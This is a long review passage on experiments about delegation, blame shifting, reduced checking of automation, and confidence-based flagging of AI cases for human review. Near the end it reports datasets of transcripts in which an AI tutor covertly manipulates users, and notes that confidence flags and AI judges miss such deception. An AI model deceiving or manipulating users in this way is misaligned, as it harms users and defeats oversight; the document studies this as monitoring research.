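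The participants were students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, and worked from short profiles of the test-takers. Sele and Chugunova selected human estimates that nearly matched the model's and told participants that both sources were equally accurate, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles. Participants who believed this had no reason to prefer either source for its accuracy.

Participants who had to give up the decision completely chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. Those who could adjust the recommendation chose it 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. They were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did adjust the worst recommendations, they tended to change them by less.

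In the group that could not adjust anything, choosing the human meant that another person's judgement became the decision. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to deferral to a second human, but the other person had made the estimate beforehand, in a separate study, and never received a case from anyone. The 34 per cent of choices that went to a human are also not a deferral rate, because participants were choosing between two sources of help, not between keeping a case and passing it on. The result suggests that people will not automatically prefer a human as second decision-maker when they think an algorithm is just as good, at least among students at a technical university doing a statistical task.

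The finding on adjustments may matter more for the loan officer. If people overlook the largest errors when they can correct them, they may also overlook them when they can refer the case. This doesn't strictly follow, because an officer who doesn't know how to adjust a score might still suspect that it is wrong and refer the case.

*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 611 participants on the online platform Prolific could keep a decision or give it up. They played a farmer who uses the hours of sunshine, the temperature and the wind speed to predict how much water two invented crops need. Participants received a useful hint for the easy crop, to ignore temperature and concentrate on wind, but had to work out the relationship for the hard crop themselves.

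All participants first studied 20 past rounds, including the AI's predictions and errors, and then practised for 10 rounds with feedback. In the 10 rounds that counted, they made their own prediction for each crop and decided whether to replace it with the AI's prediction, which they could not see. The bonus depended on one of these rounds, drawn at random. A perfect prediction earned 35 coins, each point of error cost one coin, and delegation was free.

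The AI made the best possible predictions for both crops, for the easy crop only, or for the hard crop only. Erlei and colleagues also varied the random noise in the crops' water needs. For half the participants, the noise was small but present in almost every round, and for the rest it was usually absent but occasionally large. The ranges below cover both noise versions.

| Crop and AI | Delegated by participants less accurate than the AI | Delegated by participants more accurate than the AI |
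|---|---|---|
| Easy crop, accurate AI | 46–52% | *almost no such participants* |
| Easy crop, flawed AI | 55% | 10–20% |
| Hard crop, accurate AI | 71–78% | *no such participants* |
| Hard crop, flawed AI | 55–56% | 25–30% |

When delegation is free, c/L is zero, and a participant should delegate whenever the AI's expected error is smaller than their own. By this rule, nearly everyone should have delegated every prediction to the accurate AI. Instead, participants made about half of the easy predictions themselves, although their predictions were on average 5 to 7 points further off than the AI's. On the hard crop, their predictions were 10 to 11 points further off, and they still made more than a fifth of them themselves.

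When the AI was flawed, people who were more accurate than it rightly delegated much less than people who were less accurate. But the less accurate participants still kept almost half of their predictions, and some of the more accurate ones delegated predictions they should have kept. On the hard crop, the flaw also discouraged delegation by people who would have gained from it. They gave the flawed AI about 55 per cent of their predictions, whereas participants gave the accurate AI 71 to 78 per cent.

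This experiment shows whether people delegate the right kind of task. It is weaker evidence of whether they pick the right cases within a task, because the accurate AI had the same expected advantage in every round. The loan officer has the harder job of picking individual files from one pile. She also has less information, since few banks would give her a chart of her colleague's last 20 errors.

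### Judging the other decision-maker

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) is a preregistered study that tracked 240 American adults' estimates of an AI's accuracy and their confidence in themselves over 7,200 decisions. Participants made ten decisions in each of three tasks, which were checking sentences for grammatical errors, planning day trips and answering questions about pictures. For each decision, they could answer themselves or let the AI answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 30 per cent of the grammar items, 60 per cent of the trips and 90 per cent of the pictures.

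After each decision, participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next item right and how confident they were in their own ability.

Both estimates affected whether participants delegated. In a model that included both, rating the AI 10 points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 21 per cent, while rating oneself 10 points higher lowered them by about 14 per cent. The two count almost equally, roughly as they should if people compare one with the other. But the response is weak. Suppose a participant gives the AI a 50 per cent chance and herself a 90 per cent chance, then reverses these figures. According to the model, her odds of delegating would be four times higher, so her probability of delegating could rise from 33 to 67 per cent. Someone who followed the deferral rule would go from never delegating to always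 delegating. Part of this gap may arise because answers on a 100-point scale only roughly record what people think.

Participants' beliefs about the AI moved in the right direction after each result, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. To calculate how far each person's belief should move, Biswas and colleagues asked participants at the start of each task what they would think of the AI after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer.

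Participants also carried their impressions of the AI from one task into the next. Someone whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy on one task, such as grammar, did not predict its accuracy on another, such as pictures. A little carryover could be reasonable, because it was the same AI and people who know nothing about a new task need some starting point.

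Erlei and colleagues found a similar effect on delegation itself. When the AI made large errors on the hard crop, participants delegated fewer predictions for the easy crop, although its accuracy there was unchanged. The share fell from 46 to 35 per cent with frequent small noise and from 52 to 41 per cent with rare large noise. The second drop is less certain because, although it was significant in a simple comparison of averages, it was significant in the main regression only after the researchers controlled for numeracy and attitude to risk. Errors on the easy crop did not consistently reduce delegation of the hard one. Delegation of the hard crop fell from 78 to 73 per cent with frequent small noise, which was not significant, and rose from 71 to 82 per cent with rare large noise, which the researchers had not expected.

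If people judge colleagues the same way, an officer who has seen a colleague mishandle two mortgages might stop sending him self-employed applicants, even though he may assess those very well. Neither experiment tests this, because the recipient was always an AI. The officer might know her colleague's training and could ask him how sure he is, but she might also pass files to him for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as avoiding blame.

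She would get less feedback than the participants did. Those in the belief study learned the correct answer after every decision, and those in the crop study learned it in practice rounds, but the bank may wait years to see whether a loan is repaid. If she also revises her opinion of her colleague half as fast as she should, that opinion could stay wrong for a long time.

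## Experiments on over-delegation and reduced care

A loan officer may over-delegate by sending a file to a colleague even when she expects him to do no better, because he will then be responsible if the decision is wrong. Having him available may also make her read files less carefully, including those she decides herself. The two effects need separate evidence, because the number of files she passes on is weak evidence of how well she read the rest.

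### Passing on the blame

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher isolated the motive of shifting blame with a game in which the second player had no advantage in skill. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the first two players and 1 each for the other two, the receivers. In some versions, he could instead delegate the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. In some versions, one of the receivers could spend a point to take up to 7 points away from the other players.

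When the receivers could not punish anyone, 17 per cent of first players delegated. When they could, 56 per cent did. The average punishments for an unfair split show why:

| Who or what chose the unfair split | Points taken from first player | Points taken from second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Second player, when the first could only be fair or delegate | 1.53 | 2.85 |
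| A die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

A first player who delegated lost less than a third as many points as one who chose the unfair split himself. Even leaving the choice to a die, which had a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair split, reduced the loss somewhat.

Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning the first player an expected 5.93 points, against 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. But being able to delegate did not make the outcomes fairer. When punishment was possible, 61 per cent of groups ended with the fair split if the first player could delegate, compared with 63 per cent if he could not.

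A separate group of 96 students played the game with delegation and punishment for ten rounds. The receivers did not learn to blame the first player more, and delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl (2013) removed the second player's option to choose the fair split. Delegating then guaranteed an unfair outcome, yet first players who acted selfishly through the second player were still punished less and earned more than those who did so directly.

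The deferral rule can include this motive. Suppose the officer cares only about blame, and receives 4.27 units of it for a wrong decision she made herself and 1.31 for one her colleague made. If q₁ is her probability of error and q₂ is his, she will prefer to pass a file on whenever 4.27q₁ > 1.31q₂, which holds until he is about 3.3 times as likely to err as she is. She therefore expects less blame if she sends a file she would get wrong 10 per cent of the time to someone who would get it wrong 30 per cent of the time. She ignores the deferral cost because the bank pays it.

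This is an extreme case, since most officers presumably also care about getting the file right. The ratio comes from people punishing selfishness that had cost them money, and a manager judging an honest mistake may divide the blame quite differently.

### Decisions that affect someone else

Avoiding blame from others is only part of why people delegate. Steffel (2016), in *With great power, comes great responsibility, so why do so many leaders pass the buck?*, describes experiments she published that year with Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham as "Passing the Buck". People were two to three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when making it for someone else as when making it for themselves.

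Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* describes one scenario in which participants imagined choosing a business-trip hotel for themselves or for their boss, and could leave the choice to an office manager. They delegated more often when the booking was for the boss, especially when the options were two-star rather than five-star hotels.

In another version, all the hotels were unappealing, and the boss either would or would not know who had chosen. Participants delegated more when the boss would know, which suggests they feared blame. But even when the boss would not know, they delegated more than when booking for themselves. So even a bank that never blamed its officers for bad loans might see some over-delegation, because people dislike feeling responsible for harm to others.

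The choice of recipient gives more reason for concern. Participants generally preferred to delegate to an expert, but when every option was unappealing they would also delegate to a co-worker with no relevant expertise, as long as that person could take over the responsibility. They avoided delegating to people of lower status because they expected to keep the blame. An officer who behaved this way would send awkward files to a manager rather than a junior specialist, even if the specialist had the lower error rate. However, these were mostly imagined choices, and a ratio of two or three is weak evidence of how many extra files a working officer would send.

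Across eight experiments in *Delegating Decisions* (2017), Steffel and Williams also found that people delegated difficult consumer choices whether or not the other person knew more than they did. In a pilot, 196 people imagined ending up with an ice cream they disliked. They rated their own responsibility at 5.91 out of 7 if they had picked the flavour and 4.52 if they had let the server pick. So they expected delegation to relieve them of some responsibility, but they still held themselves more responsible than the server, whom they rated at 3.27.

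Other experiments found that people delegate too little. Participants in *Are Choosers Losers* (2016), by Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, gave up money to keep control of choices that affected their own payoffs, and overconfidence did not explain it. Many of the participants in the crop experiment by Erlei and colleagues likewise made predictions themselves that they could have left to a more accurate AI. In both experiments, people were deciding on their own behalf. A loan officer decides for an applicant and for the bank, so her position is closer to that of the person booking the boss's hotel, although pride in her own judgement may make her less willing to delegate.

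Concern about her colleague's reaction could also make a reviewer defer less. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research: How to Delegate Decision-Making Strategically* warns managers that handing a decision to an employee can damage the relationship when the outcome may be bad, the decision lies outside the employee's duties and it mainly affects others. It recommends asking for advice instead. This concern is probably weaker where deferral is an official option, because taking cases is part of the second decision-maker's job.

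### Less checking when someone else is watching

People also take less care when they think another person or an automated system is keeping watch. Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment in which 80 students worked alone on a simulated flight. They tracked a target, watched gauges and responded when their aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced most of these events but did not announce six. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18 of them.

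Adding a second person did not solve the problem in Skitka's next experiment, in which 48 people worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, all with the aid. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. Participants had learned that the gauges and map were always right. Individuals and pairs together missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31 per cent) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54 per cent). Neither figure differed significantly between people working alone and pairs. The published account by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000 drew the same conclusion.

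If one person misses 31 per cent of events, two people who watched independently and spoke up would together miss only about 10 per cent. With 48 crews of each kind, a difference that large should have been visible. But the co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems and could not press the response buttons themselves, so they had less chance to help than a second watcher with nothing else to do. Skitka didn't measure how often each person looked at the gauges, so the result could reflect reduced effort, divided attention or shared trust in the aid.

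In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) measured checking among 36 participants, nearly all students, who ran a simulated chemical plant control room. One of their three tasks was to verify an automated system's 144 diagnoses by opening two readings for each. Some participants had sole responsibility, while others believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's joint performance would count.

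| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| Each person working with a partner | 85 | 59% |
| At least one member of the pair | 125 | 87% |

The drop from 78 to 59 per cent is an example of social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own. Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can fully cancel the gain from adding a second person, because the pairs' combined total was not significantly higher than that of people working alone.

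That conclusion is a little too strong. The pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked, compared with 32 for a person alone. Two people each checking independently at the solo rate would have left about 7. Loafing therefore removed roughly half of the possible gain, and the remaining half could easily go undetected in a sample this small. However, the pairs' lead was clear only in the first two of the twelve four-minute blocks. It then almost vanished, as people working alone checked more and people with partners checked slightly less.

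The automation in this experiment never failed, so these rates show how often participants checked it, not how often they detected failures. Cymek and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which participants with a supposed partner also checked less and were more likely to miss failures.

One explanation of loafing, from the psychologists Karau and Williams, is that people work on a shared task only as hard as they think their effort matters. If a partner checks 59 per cent of diagnoses, a person's own check matters only for the other 41 per cent. If so, deferral should cause less loafing than parallel monitoring. The loan officer's colleague sees only the files she sends him, so nobody else will catch what she misses on the files she keeps.

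But she has to start reading a file before she knows whether she will keep it. If she gets used to sending on whatever looks awkward at first glance, she may skim and miss hidden problems. Her colleague may skim too if he assumes she has already checked the figures. None of these monitoring experiments included an option to defer, so they do not show how large either effect would be.

Even a small loss of care could cancel the gain from deferral. In the earlier example of 1,000 files, the officer who doubted too much kept 690, got 30 of those wrong, and gained the bank 800 under free deferral. Since an error costs 100, eight more mistakes on the files she kept would cancel that gain, raising her error rate on them from only 4.3 to 5.5 per cent. The discerning officer kept 850 files and gained the bank 4,000, so she would have to make 40 more mistakes, raising her error rate from 3.5 to 8.2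 per cent.

### Fewer options and felt responsibility

Allowing deferral only for flagged cases may curb over-delegation, but an overseer with fewer options might also feel less responsible for what happens. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied this with 274 online participants who oversaw a simulated delivery drone.

Each participant watched ten short flight videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. The interface then showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine situations, the AI never removed the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone saw a bad outcome before answering questions about responsibility.

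Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood the situation less well. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two, four and six actions. Accuracy and speed likewise improved only when a single action was left. Participants in every group could still refuse, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

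A loan officer with an unflagged file can still accept the AI's recommendation or override it, so the drone result gives some reason to hope that she would feel just as responsible without the option to defer. But the comparison is loose. The greyed-out actions were bad ones, whereas a flagging system that misses a difficult file takes away what may be the officer's best choice. She might then blame the system for the error, or treat the lack of a flag as a sign that the file is safe. Faas and colleagues' participants also had no second person to turn to, and with about 70 people in each group, finding no difference between two and six actions does not prove that there is none.

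Automatic referral looks more like the single-action condition. If she feels less responsible for the referred files, that may do little harm as long as the colleague knows that the decision is now his. It would matter more if she also had to send him an accurate note on the file and stopped writing it carefully.

How responsible people say they feel is only a rough guide to how carefully they work. In Cymek and colleagues' study, participants working in pairs checked far fewer diagnoses than those working alone, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated or liable they said they felt.

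### What might reduce over-delegation and carelessness

Participants in Steffel's experiments were less likely to delegate if they would still be officially responsible for the outcome. The deferral rule suggests why this could also improve decisions. If an officer is equally accountable for an error whoever makes it, deferring protects her only if her colleague is less likely to get the case wrong. However, the experiments show only that people delegate less, and some of the deferrals they give up may have been useful. Officers may also think it unfair to answer for a colleague's mistakes.

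The evidence that accountability makes people check is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights, and telling some of them that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. In an after-the-fact comparison, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

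In Skitka's experiment, participants who learned about the typical errors people make with automated aids followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Telling people that they must verify every instruction did not help significantly, and neither did printing "Verify" next to each one. None of the three measures made people notice more of the events that the aid failed to announce. A loan officer faces this kind of failure when no flag appears.

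*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments on whether feedback about individual performance can reduce loafing in pairs. This feedback concerns a person's own monitoring, but an officer who passes on too many files needs to know how often her colleague reached a different decision and whether he was right.

The content of such feedback matters a lot. Bartling and Fischbacher's players received full feedback after each of their ten rounds and delegated more over time, apparently because they saw that delegating paid. An officer who learns only that nobody blamed her for the files she passed on could likewise conclude that passing files on is in her interest.

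First players in Bartling and Fischbacher's game paid nothing to delegate. The average payoffs suggest that a fee of about 1.1 points per delegation would have made the fair split as profitable as delegating, provided that everyone else behaved as before. The experiment did not test how people would respond to such a fee.

Charging a fee for deferral could also stop useful deferrals while leaving wasteful ones in place. Suppose the officer who cares only about blame, with the weights of 4.27 and 1.31 used above, has two files. On the first, she and her colleague each have a 25 per cent chance of error, so passing it on saves her 0.74 units of blame but does not benefit the bank. On the second, she has a 15 per cent chance of error and he has a 2 per cent chance. Passing it on saves her only 0.61 units of blame, but it gains the bank 3 if an error costs 100 and a deferral costs 10. A fee worth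 0.7 units to her would make her keep the second file and still pass on the first. The fee works as intended only if she is also held responsible for her colleague's decisions.

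## Experiments that send people only the cases flagged as uncertain

In the delegation experiments, people chose which cases to hand over. Other researchers have tested automatic referral, in which a rule based on the AI's confidence selects cases for people to decide. The participants are therefore in the position of the loan officer's colleague. The results are still relevant to flag-restricted deferral, because an officer who may pass on only flagged files also depends on how well the flag selects them and how well her colleague handles them.

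### Turning confidence into a flag

Flagging uncertain cases requires a confidence score for each case and a rule for which scores to flag. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) took the scores from the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word when it generates text. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether a statement was true or false and compared the probabilities of the two answers. If "true" has a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, the raw score is 0.6 divided by their sum, 0.8, which gives 0.75. They then calibrated the scores by sorting the statements into 200 groups and replacing each score with the share of statements in its group that were true.

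Some models do not provide these probabilities. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answer each question 20 times and rate its confidence each time. They took the most common answer, averaged the ratings that came with it, and calibrated that average on questions they had set aside.

The rule for flagging cases can be a single cut-off or a band. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, flagged every photograph whose score fell between two limits. They tried many pairs of limits and looked for the pair that made the combined AI and human answers most accurate at an acceptable deferral rate.

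Calibration alone does not make a flag useful. If an AI system is right on 77 per cent of files and gives every file a confidence of 77 per cent, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its confidence which files to check. Its confidence also has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues measured this with a standard statistic, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On 306 items that asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, the figure was about 50 per cent, no better than chance, for all 39 versions of the confidence score they tried. On 191 items from eight datasets, it reached 81 per cent. Some of that may come from separating hard datasets from easy ones, which would not help a bank choose which files to check when they are all of one kind.

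Even a useful flag can miss most of the AI's errors. Bondi and colleagues' limits marked 1,297 of about 150,000 photographs. The AI was right on 57.7 per cent of the marked photographs and 97.8 per cent of the rest, which implies that the flag caught about 550 errors and missed about 3,300. It therefore caught one error in seven while marking fewer than 1 per cent of the photographs, which is far better than chance. Xu and colleagues' flag was weaker. It marked about an eighth of their test questions, and these contained about a quarter of the AI's errors, twice as many as a random selection would have caught.

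### Why flagged cases are hard for people too

A photograph that is hard for an AI system to classify may show an animal that is distant, camouflaged or half out of the frame, which also makes it hard for people. When Bondi and colleagues had participants judge deferred photographs without seeing the AI's prediction, the participants were right on 66.3 per cent of the photographs the AI got right but only 50.5 per cent of those it got wrong, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

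Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern across reading comprehension, factual questions, science problems and other tasks. Individual participants working without AI help answered 43.5 per cent of all the test questions correctly, but only 28.4 per cent of the 122 for which the AI's confidence was lowest. The AI's accuracy also fell, from 68.9 to 37.7 per cent, but remained higher than the participants'. Sending each of those 122 questions to one unaided person instead of using the AI's answer would therefore have added about nine errors per hundred questions sent, and would also have taken up people's time.

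The result depends on whether the flag picks out the AI's errors or only the cases where it is uncertain. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), people reviewed statements about non-disclosure agreements of the kind that a model would defer. Their F1 score, which combines how many of their positive answers were right with how many true positives they found, was only 34.2 per cent. Yet the paper estimates that deferral would raise the combined score from 88.7 to 92.6 per cent and take 14 hours of human time, compared with 123 hours for reviewing everything. The estimate assumes a perfect flag that sends people every case the model gets wrong and no others, so even poor reviewers cannot do worse than the model on those cases. A real flag would also send them some cases the model got right, and they could change those answers to wrong ones.

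Some flagged cases may look hard only because the recorded answer is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had apparently misclassified, and for 12 of them the recorded answer was wrong or ambiguous. A bank that scored its second decision-maker against records like these would underestimate that person's accuracy.

### Telling people that a case was flagged

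Bondi and colleagues used photographs from camera traps in the Serengeti, which take a picture whenever something moves nearby. About seven in ten show no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. The AI filters out the empty ones and passes those it is unsure about to a person. Bondi and colleagues estimate that this would leave about 3 hours of human work a month instead of 302. The 302-hour figure appears to be based on ten seconds for every photograph, although they estimate that easy ones take one second. Allowing one second for the easy ones, checking everything would take about 33 hours.

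In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 deferred photographs. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI's predictions were right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. The researchers did not tell participants that the AI had deferred on all 80.

| What accompanied the photograph | Participants' accuracy |
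|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| A note that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.6% |
| The note and the prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from other averages in the paper. The note raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when it appeared alone, possibly because participants took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult and looked more carefully. Bondi and colleagues did not record how long participants looked, so they could not check this. The effect may also depend on the contrast with photographs that had no note, which made up half of those each participant saw. A reviewer who knows that the queue contains only cases the AI was unsure about may soon stop paying attention to that uncertainty.

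The AI's prediction did harm because wrong predictions misled people more than right ones helped them. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs the AI got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on those it got right. Bondi and colleagues' explanation is that participants tended to agree with the AI when it was right even without seeing its prediction, so the prediction could change few of those answers. On photographs the AI got wrong, participants were close to guessing, and people who were unsure were the most likely to follow the prediction.

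Given these effects, showing people the AI's prediction would leave their accuracy unchanged overall if the AI were right on about 63 per cent of deferred photographs. In the experiment it was right on 50 per cent, and showing the prediction lowered accuracy by about 1.8 points. In the full set of deferred photographs it was right on nearly 58 per cent, so accuracy would fall by only about 0.7 points. Because the AI did worse on the experiment's photographs than on the full set, the experiment probably also exaggerates how far people outperform the AI on the photographs it defers.

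The messages also have less effect on the whole system than on the deferred cases. With about 1 per cent of cases deferred, a gain of 3.5 points would correct some 45 of the 150,000 photographs. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern everywhere. Two specialists who took the same survey also did better with the note, but their responses to the combinations of messages differed.

### Letting the AI decide the confident cases

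Agarwal and colleagues studied which cases a person should decide. Their participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned the correct answer after each statement. In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw GPT-4o's calibrated probability that the statement was true.

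The August 2026 version of the paper uses these data to compare the AI's accuracy at each probability with the accuracy of people who saw that probability. People were less accurate than the AI when its probability was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, and more accurate in between. At 50 per cent, where the AI's answer was no better than a guess, people were right 62 per cent of the time.

From this curve, the researchers could predict the accuracy of arrangements they had not yet tried, on the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. In a second stage, with new participants, they tested five arrangements:

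| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, people otherwise | No probability specific to the statement | 74.7% |
| People always | One of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% |
| People always | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People always | No probability specific to the statement | 68.9% |

Every result was within 1.6 points of the prediction. The largest miss was in the last row, where people did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements the AI is confident about are also slightly easier for people.

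The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people, who were shown the AI's probability. It was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having people decide every case with the same help, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, which was right on 73.3 per cent of statements. It also reduced the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting statements decided by the AI as zero.

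But the arrangement ignores the cost of the human time it still uses. People decided about 45 per cent of the statements, so a gain of 1.6 points means they avoided only about 3.5 errors per hundred deferrals. By the deferral rule, deferring is worthwhile on average only if a deferral costs less than 3.5 per cent of what an error costs. An organisation with higher deferral costs should narrow the band towards 50 per cent, where people improve on the AI by about 12 points. At the bank's original threshold of 12.5 points, hardly any statement would be worth sending.

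### Less effort when the AI looks confident

Participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a probability of 50 per cent. This may be reasonable, since there is less to gain from checking an AI that is confident and well calibrated. Participants were less accurate on these statements than if they had simply copied the AI, so the main problem was under-reliance rather than over-reliance.

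In an analysis they had not preregistered, Agarwal and colleagues traced most of this to overconfidence. They estimate that people would have been 1.7 points more accurate if they had weighed their own information correctly, but only 0.1 points more accurate if they had weighed the AI's correctly. Earlier research found the reverse in professional radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight but judged their own information well. A loan officer's colleague might resemble either group.

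People who saw the AI's probability for each statement put in less effort mainly when the AI was confident. Compared with people who saw no individual probability, they spent about 7 seconds less on statements the AI rated above 75 per cent and 4 seconds less on those it rated below 25 per cent. For statements in between, the difference was about 1 second and not statistically significant. Sending people only the uncertain cases therefore avoids most of the loss of effort.

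### A stronger AI and a harder remainder

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, replaced GPT-4o. The AI alone would be right on 86.4 per cent of statements. Sending people the 13.9 per cent of statements in the uncertain band would raise accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points. Having people decide every case with the AI's help would lower it to 83.0 per cent. Most of the statements sent to people would lie near the edges of the band, where a person adds little.

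This is a projection, because no participants worked with the new model. It assumes that people shown a probability of 50 per cent would be right as often as they were with GPT-4o, which may be too optimistic. GPT-4o had no web access, so it was uncertain about many facts that participants could look up. If a stronger model is still uncertain about a statement after a web search, a person with a search engine will probably struggle to judge it too, and the gain would be even smaller.

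Better models could leave people with a small set of cases that neither people nor the AI handle well. The hardest questions in Xu and colleagues' study already fit this pattern. Neither the AI nor the majority vote of three unaided participants was right on any of the 11 flagged test items from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

### Whether to show the AI's answer

Xu and colleagues gave a separate group of participants the AI's two most likely answers to each of the 122 low-confidence questions, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, with most of the gain coming from questions the AI had answered correctly:

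| | Unaided | With the AI's two answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 questions the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| 76 questions the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points, not significant |

When the AI was wrong, participants still adopted one of its suggestions 61 per cent of the time. Those who did were right in 22.0 per cent of cases, compared with 28.9 per cent for those who rejected the suggestions. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. However, accuracy on these questions did not fall, and many of the people who adopted a wrong suggestion would probably have been wrong anyway. The margins of error around the two gains also overlap, so the study does not firmly establish that the AI helped less when it was wrong.

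The comparison with the AI is more discouraging. People who saw its answers were right on 38.3 per cent of the questions, and the AI alone was right on 37.7 per cent. Seeing the answers made up for people's lower accuracy, but a gain of 0.6 percentage points over the AI alone is almost no reason to pay people to make the decision.

Adding reviewers did not solve the problem. The majority vote of three people was right on 35.2 per cent of the questions without the AI's answers and on 38.5 per cent with them. Those answers raised individuals' accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but the group's by only about 3. One possible reason is that people who all see the same suggestions make more of the same mistakes, so a vote corrects fewer of them.

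The effect of showing people the AI's answer varied across these studies. Camera-trap participants did worse when they saw it, participants in Xu and colleagues' study did better, and in the fact-checking experiment it added a statistically insignificant 0.2 points. The form of the answer may explain part of the difference. The camera-trap message gave only a prediction, as though the AI were certain. The fact-checkers saw a calibrated probability, and a figure of 55 per cent gives little reason to follow the AI. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), which covered all cases, not just uncertain ones, found that people were slightly more accurate when they saw the AI's uncertainty than when they saw only its prediction.

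The benefit of flagging also depends on how often the AI is right on the flagged cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested the effect of hiding an AI's predictions from clinicians diagnosing pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The researchers hid 28 of 135 predictions, chosen because only about 10 per cent of them were correct. This reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall but led to more missed diagnoses. A real confidence flag would rarely select predictions this inaccurate, so hiding the ones it flagged would bring less benefit. And if a missed diagnosis is much worse than a false alarm, even a gain in overall accuracy may not justify the extra missed diagnoses.

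*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) reports a more favourable result from a pilot study of a language model that defers uncertain cases and offers guidance on them. Every participant became more accurate with the guidance, and on average they outperformed both unguided people and the model. The guidance helped them reach the right answer even when the model was wrong. Participants apparently made their own prediction before deciding whether to change it, which may have made them more critical.

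The loan officer may have sent the file to her colleague because she doubted the AI's recommendation to reject it. If he sees that recommendation before he has read the tax returns, it may sway him towards rejection, and the AI's opinion will have been counted twice. It seems sensible to tell him that the file was flagged, let him record a provisional decision, and only then show him the AI's calibrated probability. In the three larger experiments, people who saw the AI's answer saw it from the start, so the results do not test this order.

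### What a confidence flag leaves out

Confidence flags worked worst on the deception tasks, where human judgement could help most. One dataset contained transcripts of an AI tutor covertly trying to get its user to do something unsafe. People caught attempts at social manipulation that the AI judging the transcripts missed, such as steering a researcher towards revealing an email address, while the AI caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. The AI's confidence did not reflect either kind of error. A flag could instead mark certain types of case, or cases where the first overseer and the AI disagree.

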